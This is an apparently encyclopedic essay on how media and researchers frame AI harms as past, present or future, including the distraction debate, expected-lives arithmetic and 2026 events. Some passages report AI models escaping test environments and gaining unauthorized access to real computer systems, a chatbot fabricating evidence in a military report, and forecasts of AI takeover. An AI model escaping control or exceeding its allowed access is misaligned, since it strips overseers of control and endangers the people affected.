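# Past, Present or Future Harms: How the Media and the Public Frame AI Safety

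## How AI harms came to be divided into past, present and future

Artificial intelligence (AI) can produce a wrong score for a defendant in court or a fake video that ruins a reputation, and some researchers fear that systems much more capable than today's could escape human control. Journalists, politicians and researchers often sort these harms by time, into those AI has already done, those it is doing now and those it may do later, up to human extinction. They disagree about which should get priority, which affects what donors fund and what governments regulate. This disagreement began before late 2022, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public.

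### What the three periods mean

A past harm is damage that an AI system has already caused. The public usually learns of it through an investigation, a lawsuit or an incident record. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) cite the newsroom ProPublica's finding that software many judges used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A present harm, also called an immediate harm or risk, is damage that AI systems are causing now. Deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings that show real people doing things they never did, are a common example.

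A future harm is damage that more capable systems or wider use may cause later. The most serious kind is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. A future harm may be only months away. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet only six months later (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*).

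Job loss fits all three periods. An illustrator whose clients switched to an image generator in 2024 has suffered a past harm. A firm that leaves its junior posts empty today because software does the work is causing a present one. According to the investor site Longport, Amodei repeated in a January 2026 essay his forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which would be a future harm. Anyone who codes newspaper articles or writes survey questions has to assign unemployment to one period, and that choice can change the totals considerably.

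The labels are confusing partly because they combine three questions: when a harm occurs, how certain it is, and how severe it is. People take "present" to mean documented and limited in scale, and "future" to mean conjectural and enormous. Those associations often hold, but not always. Deepfake fraud next year is a future harm, yet it is about as safe a prediction as this field offers, and it would not threaten civilization. Present harms can also be considered severe. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), counted misinformation, workforce disruption, bias and privacy infringements among AI's "catastrophic risks to society", a phrase that others reserve for engineered pandemics or a machine takeover.

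Some participants in the debate would rather classify risks as grounded or speculative than by when they occur. People who dismiss talk of extinction think the danger is unreal, or that nobody can know whether it is real. They seldom object to its timing. People who rank extinction first do so because everyone would die and because they think it could happen within decades, not because it lies in the future. Most of them would be working on something else if they expected it in a thousand years.

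This pair of labels describes the split better than "current" and "future" do. For example, the worry that a few technology companies will gather too much power usually appears on lists of current harms, although much of it is still conjecture. But calling a harm "speculative" comes close to judging it, and a speculative harm can become real. For years, an AI system escaping its test environment was a thought experiment. Then in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had done so and had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as the Associated Press recounts in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

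### Two research communities

By convention, the research community called AI ethics deals with present harms, and the one called AI safety deals with future catastrophe. AI ethics researchers study biased decisions, surveillance, working conditions and corporate power. Many of them meet at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Among the best known are Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, who with two colleagues wrote the widely read 2021 "stochastic parrots" critique of large language models. AI safety researchers study how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves and how to prevent catastrophic misuse. Central figures include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The community's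 biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. The term used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an April 2023 guide to AI's factions. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the term to "election integrity", in that everybody supports it but its meaning depends on the speaker.

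Until recently, the safety community also spoke to a narrow audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which built a pipeline of people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. ControlAI, an advocacy group, now pays popular video creators to reach the general public, and one episode it sponsored of the YouTube series SciShow drew 1.8 million views.

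Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the division into two camps a false binary in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*. They describe the stereotype of each camp and its complaints about the other, then discuss where the two really differ and where they are alike. Some people share concerns with the other camp. Amodei is as central to the safety camp as anyone, yet the dangers in his January 2026 essay included major job losses and a "concentration of economic power", as Futurism noted, and critics of the technology industry had been raising both for years. Still, the two clusters exist. They have had separate conferences and largely separate funders, and reporters looking for two sides to a story have known where to find them.

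### Framing, agenda-setting and salience

Media research has two established ideas about what happens when one kind of harm gets the headlines, and the first is framing. Entman (1993) explained in *Framing* that writers frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and give those parts prominence, which favors a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is to blame or what should be done. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

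The same four steps apply to news about AI. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers. One reporter describes this as a security failure, blames a careless company and presents audits and fines as the remedy. Another describes it as an early sign of machines that people cannot control, blames a race between laboratories and quotes experts who want to slow down. Both articles can be entirely accurate, but the first is about a present harm and the second is about a future one.

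To show that wording matters, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the safe option as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same option was described as 400 deaths. A frame also draws attention away from what it leaves out, and Entman thought these omissions might matter as much as what it includes. He cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, who bring their own ideas to what they read. The same caution applies to studies that count headlines about AI.

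The second idea is agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people and governments consider important. Its founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), tested a remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Meanwhile, they sorted the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts by topic.

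The two rankings matched almost perfectly. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' own priorities was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures compare the voters as a group with the media as a group, over a handful of issues, so they are weak evidence about any one reader. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. Editors might have been following their readers. Ten years and many imitations later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) described the result as "considerable confusion", with researchers still divided over which way the influence ran. The field went on to study which attributes of an issue the news emphasizes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this step took the field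 closer to framing.

Both literatures use the word salience, in slightly different senses. Entman uses it to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is. In agenda-setting research and most polling, it means how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Salience in this second sense is separate from worry, because someone can tell a pollster that she is very afraid of AI but never mention it when asked to name the country's biggest problems.

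The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. These are two parts of a single issue, whereas McCombs and Shaw's Chapel Hill study looked at separate issues, such as foreign policy and law and order. Agenda-setting theory alone doesn't settle whether news about one part would reduce attention to the other or increase attention to both by putting AI as a whole higher on the agenda.

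### From the blind spot to the spring of 2023

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early and influential version of the complaint in *Nature* in October 2016. They had helped organize four White House workshops on AI that year and came away worried. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI systems, but nobody had an agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on the people concerned. They called this gap a "blind spot" in their title. One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, which the program had learned from.

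Crawford and Calo thought hypothetical situations had dominated public debate for several years. The main one was a superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity, followed by the question of whom a driverless car should hit if it has to hit someone. They asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more research on deployed systems. They gave no count of news stories or grants to show that hypotheticals dominated the debate.

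For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The interviewees sorted negative stories about AI into two types, the "existentially spectacular", in which machines surpass and overrule people, and the "individually threatening", in which AI endangers someone's livelihood or safety. They blamed the media, science fiction and big technology companies for the extremes, and thought that realistic stories about everyday uses were missing. The study reports expert opinion, as Chubb and colleagues say, and did not measure what newspapers printed. Still, it shows that specialists saw a similar split more than two years before ChatGPT, though they drew it by scale rather than by date.

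In the spring of 2023 existential risk moved from specialist forums to front pages. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. Four events followed within eleven weeks:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter dated 22 March that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- On 29 March *Time* magazine ran an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that a pause was too little and that the world should shut AI development down.
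- In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

These texts differ in the harms they cover, though people remember them as a block. The pause letter raised questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilization, so it covered past, present and future harms. The May statement mentioned extinction and no other harm from AI. Most of the well-known objections that existential risk was drawing attention away from other harms date from the months just after the May statement.

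### September 2026

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024. He disliked its tone, which reminded him of religion or science fiction, but he also disliked the later shift to talk of opportunity that ignored real threats. He wrote, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and that the danger was considerably closer than in 2023. Public anger was growing at the same time, but until September 2026 the backlash in the United States centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

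On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who was staying at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill humanity within the next decade above 10 percent.

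Axios counted 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. A view can mean a second of scrolling, so the count shows how widely the posts spread rather than how many people absorbed them. But members of Congress noticed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that called for a global slowdown. He argued that companies had to pace improvements in AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on the need for a slower pace. Executives had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023 while their companies kept building AI, but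 this time they endorsed slowing its development, at least in words.

The episode also showed how much the meaning of "future" depends on a person's access to AI models. Axios observed that most people know AI as a smarter search engine, while employees of the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones. Some of what newspaper readers take for prediction therefore describes what those employees have already seen. Outsiders cannot check these claims, which is one reason critics see the warnings as marketing.

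### More than two sides

By the spring of 2023, journalists had begun to doubt that the AI safety debate had only two sides. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, counted at least three extreme positions. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, also identified three factions and described the one that fears extinction as the loudest.

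Newer camps have since joined the debate, including accelerationists, who want AI built faster and distrust most talk of danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of scaring the government into adopting rules that would suit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that this accusation was convenient for Anthropic's rivals and judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

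Opposition to AI has also spread on the right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who fear for workers, families and local communities and want limits on minors' use of chatbots or on data centers. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists" who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power. They have mostly protested and voted against data centers, but someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data center.

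Reporters new to AI now get guides to these divisions. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* began as a talk for incoming AI journalists, and one of its puzzles is how Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen has an interest of his own, since he works for a journalism center that Coefficient Giving funds, and he discloses this at the top of the guide.

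The time labels don't fit this larger group of people well. A family angry about its power bill is complaining about a present harm but has no tie to the AI ethics community. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence, which puts him in both of the old camps.

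## Arguments over which harms should come first

People who argue about past, present and future harms are often arguing about two questions at once. One is which harms deserve the most money, law and effort. The other is whether talk of extinction takes attention or resources away from harms that are happening now. The answers don't depend on each other. Someone can rank extinction first and still think that talk of it crowds deepfakes out of the news, or rank present harms first and see no sign that such talk has hurt anyone who works on them. Evidence can in principle settle the second question, but the first also depends on values.

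### The case for present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and wanted action on "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes both phrases to attack them in *Big bang, low bar*.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily M. Bender describe the harms in more detail in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that scholars can investigate these harms and check each other's findings, while claims about very powerful AI often come from company reports that outsiders cannot test because the companies withhold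 the data.

Branko Marcetic updated the case for putting present harms first in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published sixteen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In his main example, reported by CNN, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot fabricated the presence of components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials examined the report and called the operation off. Marcetic also cites reporting on the American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly used Palantir's Maven software to cut target selection from hours to minutes, and had assumed that it would catch errors in the intelligence. Marcetic argues that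 AI endangers people because institutions have adopted "flawed, error-ridden technology" too fast, not because of superintelligence.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) wants urgent legislation too, against fraud, AI-made child abuse images, copyright violation and deepfakes that subvert elections.

One argument for putting existing harms first is that they are certain. The essay *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* calls existing harmful systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". But certainty alone doesn't make a harm more dangerous, since a certain harm can be smaller than an uncertain one, which is why people insure their houses against fire. Fairness is a better argument. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025)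 reports critics' concern that present harms fall disproportionately on marginalized communities. Someone who shares that concern will not accept a comparison based only on the number of people harmed.

A third reason to put present harms first is that people know how to fix them. A regulator who finds a biased lending model can order the bank to stop using it. But *Mind the Gap!* also records an opposing complaint, which it calls the "scoping argument," that the remedies AI ethics researchers recommend may not be tractable.

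### The case for past harms

Most of the harms Marcetic cites were over by the time he wrote, and writers who favor present harms usually treat past ones as part of the same case. But past harms also deserve attention for separate reasons, mainly redress. Suppose police jail a man because face recognition software confused him with someone else. Whoever is responsible owes him compensation, even if paying him does nothing to prevent the next wrongful arrest. His claim counts for nothing under a method that ranks causes by how much future harm they prevent. Someone who believes in redress therefore rejects the method itself, and more accurate estimates of future harm would not change their mind.

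Investigators can also study past harms from beginning to end, finding out what a system did, who relied on it and which check failed. But such a record helps most when failures repeat. Price points out that cockpit checklists and hospital triage grew out of experience with familiar risks, and that nobody can learn about a novel risk by trial and error. Nobody could investigate human extinction afterwards, so the closest substitute is a near miss such as the Chinese ship, which exposes a weakness before anyone is harmed.

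### The case for future catastrophe

Those who put catastrophe first cite its scale and irreversibility. A bank can withdraw a biased model and a court can award damages, but nobody can undo extinction. Price adds a rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar": "The more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price supports this with a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Each sets the burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. Dismissing a real threat of extinction would be far worse than taking a false one seriously, so Price puts a very heavy burden on those who want to set the threat aside. In his view, the *Nature*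 editors had not come close to meeting it.

Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

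Price's rule is a sound way to decide when to take a risk seriously, but it can't be used to divide a budget between two risks that both deserve to be taken seriously, and Price wants work on short-term and long-term risks together. False alarms also use up resources. An emergency room that admits every patient with chest pain needs more beds, and critics of existential risk think that responding to it takes resources away from other victims of AI.

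### The expected-lives calculation

Analysts often compare a small chance of an enormous harm with a large chance of a smaller one by multiplying each probability by the number of deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, applied this method to fears that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated an upper limit on the risk that sounded reassuringly small. But with a world population of six billion, that limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and few people would call an experiment with that expected toll safe.

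The same arithmetic works for efforts to prevent extinction by AI:

expected lives saved = population × probability of extinction × share of that probability that the work removes

Take a population of 8 billion and a program that cuts the risk by a thousandth of its size.

| Probability of extinction | Share removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one thousandth | 800,000 |
| 1% | one thousandth | 80,000 |
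| 0.001% | one thousandth | 80 |
| 1% | one millionth | 80 |

Suppose that the same money could save 1,000 people for certain by correcting errors in medical software. If the probability of extinction is 1 percent, the extinction program saves 80 times as many lives. If the probability is 0.001 percent, the medical program saves about 12 times as many. The two break even at 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. Two people with the same values could therefore have opposite priorities because one puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell which estimate is closer.

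The last row of the table shows that tractability matters just as much. If the probability is 1 percent but the work removes only a millionth of that risk, the benefit drops to 80 lives again. The share could even be negative, because efforts to prevent the disaster would increase expected deaths if they sped up the race toward it. Fear of AI-caused extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, as Richard Seymour recounts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT.

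Critics challenge the probability first. Ball thinks the estimate of more than 10 percent by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger "seems plucked out of thin air". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns of "false precision", in which rigorous-looking mathematics hides ignorance about the future and can appeal to powerful decision-makers. Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps their reasoning, reject any probability of AI doom as invalid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes extinction seriously, concedes that the formula separates likelihood from severity "without calibrating either". It adds that two estimates may differ only because they assume different safeguards or chances of recovery.

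Price replies that risk managers always work with contested and imprecise probabilities. NASA's engineers had no large trials either, and when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options. He is right that the decision cannot wait for good numbers. But if people can honestly choose inputs that make the answer either 80 or 800,000, the result mostly reflects the opinion they already held.

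Another objection is that enormous stakes can overwhelm any probability, however small. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares the argument for making extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so showing that the loss is unlikely can't refute the argument. The researchers also note that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could end civilization. This objection doesn't apply to the example above, which counts only the 8 billion people now alive. It is stronger against arguments that also count the trillions who might live later.

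Longtermists hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that they often name AI as this century's leading source of existential risk. Doubts about that risk would therefore make poverty, global health and present AI harms relatively more attractive causes. The weight given to the future also affects how much society should give up to reduce the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides how much of society's consumption to sacrifice to remove a risk of extinction. Even if the risk is at most one in a million, the planner would sacrifice a substantial share, particularly if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth.

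The formula also counts only deaths. Deepfake pornography, refused mortgages and stolen wages kill hardly anyone, so they score close to zero. Hanna and Bender would lose an argument based on this formula under almost any probability, so they have good reason not to argue on those terms.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

So far, present harms and existential risk have competed for the same money. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms may themselves lead to existential catastrophe. Under the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control and wiping people out. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact over time, weakening the institutions, markets and trust that let a society recover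 from shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthy society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

Familiar harms in the AI ethics literature include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, discrimination and the displacement of workers. Researchers usually separate these from existential risks by scope and by whether people can recover. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh objects that this comparison considers each harm separately.

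The Chinese ship incident shows how her mechanism might begin. A chatbot's error is an ordinary present harm, but in this case an analyst trusted the software too much, the Pentagon was in a hurry to adopt AI, and two nuclear powers were already suspicious of each other. If the planes had not turned back, any disaster that followed would not have required a superintelligence.

If Kasirzadeh is right, money spent on deepfakes or election security also provides some protection against existential catastrophe, so present and future harms compete less for funding. But her hypothesis has the same measurement problem as the one it challenges. It describes a causal path without showing how likely that path is, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to set the critical thresholds. The hypothesis also doesn't give a reason to address every present harm. Wage theft through scheduling software is wrong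 whether or not it makes civilization more fragile, and a campaigner who has to show that it does has already accepted that only catastrophes count.

### When "future" means within three years

Some arguments for putting present harms first depend on catastrophe being far away. One argument in *Why They Disagree* is that if the danger is centuries off, acting now will hardly affect it and later generations will be better placed to respond. Richards and colleagues make a milder version of this argument, saying that the further ahead people forecast, the faster the unknowns multiply, until planning becomes impractical.

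Paul Christiano developed the standard technique for training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

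He has also estimated the risk, and Constantin (2026) gives the figure in her headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The two figures are compatible, because a system could have that power and not use it. He was speaking as a private citizen.

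On this timetable, a takeover could come before many of the job losses that people call near-term. Discounting the future hardly matters either, since even someone who discounts it heavily cares about the year after next. The timetable also answers a challenge in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which asked whether signatories of that year's statement on extinction believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, industry leaders should shut down their data centers at once. Christiano doesn't go that far, but Constantin quotes him as saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

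A short timetable does not make the risk more probable, though. Richards and colleagues think a rogue superintelligence would first need a fully automated economy, because AI depends on people for its power plants, chips and mines. Each step toward such an economy, they argue, would give people a chance to intervene. Anyone who accepts this argument will think Christiano's three-year forecast is wrong. People who once disagreed about whether to care about the distant future now disagree about whether a predicted event will happen before 2030, and they will know the answer by then.

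### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The causal dispute grew up mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion columns, where few people spell out their premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from such sources:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
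   - Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they push for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their bills on AI that may exist one day.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

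For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction drove the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are executives in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. To counter the claim that companies steer debate toward future harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite cases where a company had to deal with present ones. When the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the feature was taken offline. California's governor, Gavin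 Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

They also reject premise 2 as a general rule because attention is not always zero-sum, though they allow that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning bias out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might see it as a waste of effort. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

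There are reasons to discount that verdict somewhat. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group is not neutral. Much of the evidence consists of single examples, and one governor's veto is weak evidence about politicians in general. Some of the evidence is also out of date. By September 2026, laboratory heads were endorsing a slowdown and Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, so companies and politicians were doing some of what premise 1 describes. Whether this hurt efforts to address present harms was a harder question, and it remained open.

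The reconstruction also requires the critic to show more than necessary, because it makes the conclusion depend on four effects together when any one of them could be enough to cause a distraction. It gives little space to the simplest mechanism, which does not involve executives.

### Finite attention and spillover

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards and colleagues, describes how AI harms compete for limited attention and resources. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can think about only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to converge on a few topics. Those who call extinction a global priority are asking for a large share of these resources, which leaves less for other harms.

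They also argue that prioritizing existential risk may damage work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They reason that rules written for imagined future systems may not fit existing ones and can get in the way. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense as a defense against a rogue system, but they could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. Work on present problems such as manipulation, by contrast, would also help against a more capable manipulator later.

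The asymmetry is the weakest part of the model. If attention is finite, time spent on biased lending also leaves less time for extinction risk, so the competition runs both ways. Even by the essay's own account, some research on existential risk would bring immediate benefits, such as methods for detecting manipulative behavior in AI systems.

The spillover reply is that the total amount of coverage is not fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month on AI harms, all about present ones, and stories about extinction then come to make up 30 percent of the coverage. If the total stays at 100, stories about present harms fall to 70. If the total rises to 143, they stay at about 100, and if it doubles to 200, they rise to 140. The number of stories about present harms can therefore grow even as their share shrinks, so a count that reports only shares cannot distinguish distraction from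 spillover.

Swoboda and colleagues suggest that thinking about extinction may lead people to consider other risks too, because an extinction scenario can begin in many ways. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. *Mind the Gap!* gives examples of such overlap, including ethics researchers' interest in transparency and safety researchers' interest in interpretability, which both respond to models whose workings nobody can see. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also found shared problems in the two literatures, but their vocabularies differed, with catastrophic risk appearing only in the safety papers and effects on labor and the environment featuring much more in the ethics papers.

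Some direct evidence supports the reply. Headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's worry about immediate harms in survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, and Erich Grunewald's 2023 data showed that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. Neither result settles the matter for every audience, since a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between topics even if readers can worry about both.

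Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, repeated the distraction argument in an Axios interview published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said, but he argued that the focus on it was taking attention from a thousand other things "that are already going to happen". He thinks that if panic about AI settles on the idea that it will kill everyone, nobody will be able to discuss anything else. His main example was work, where he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist employees rather than replace them.

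Mollick's list of neglected subjects goes beyond present harms, and some of the subjects are not harms. He also wanted more discussion of AI as a tutor and in health care, and said journalists neglect what managers and workers are doing inside companies. He was giving his impression of the debate, not measuring it, less than two months after the busiest week of extinction news since 2023.

### Do companies promote doom for their own benefit?

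Some critics go further and say AI companies gain from the distraction. Hanna and Bender accuse corporate laboratories of publishing "pseudoscientific research reports" that point regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labor (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, warning that a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful, which appeals to investors.

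In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) separates three versions of the charge: that companies want to advertise how capable their models are, to draw attention away from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

First, Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. He also lists people who left companies to raise the alarm, some at great expense. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Second, Alexander argues that the company leaders who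 give these warnings held the same views before they had companies. Dario Amodei was debating strategy on superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Third, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

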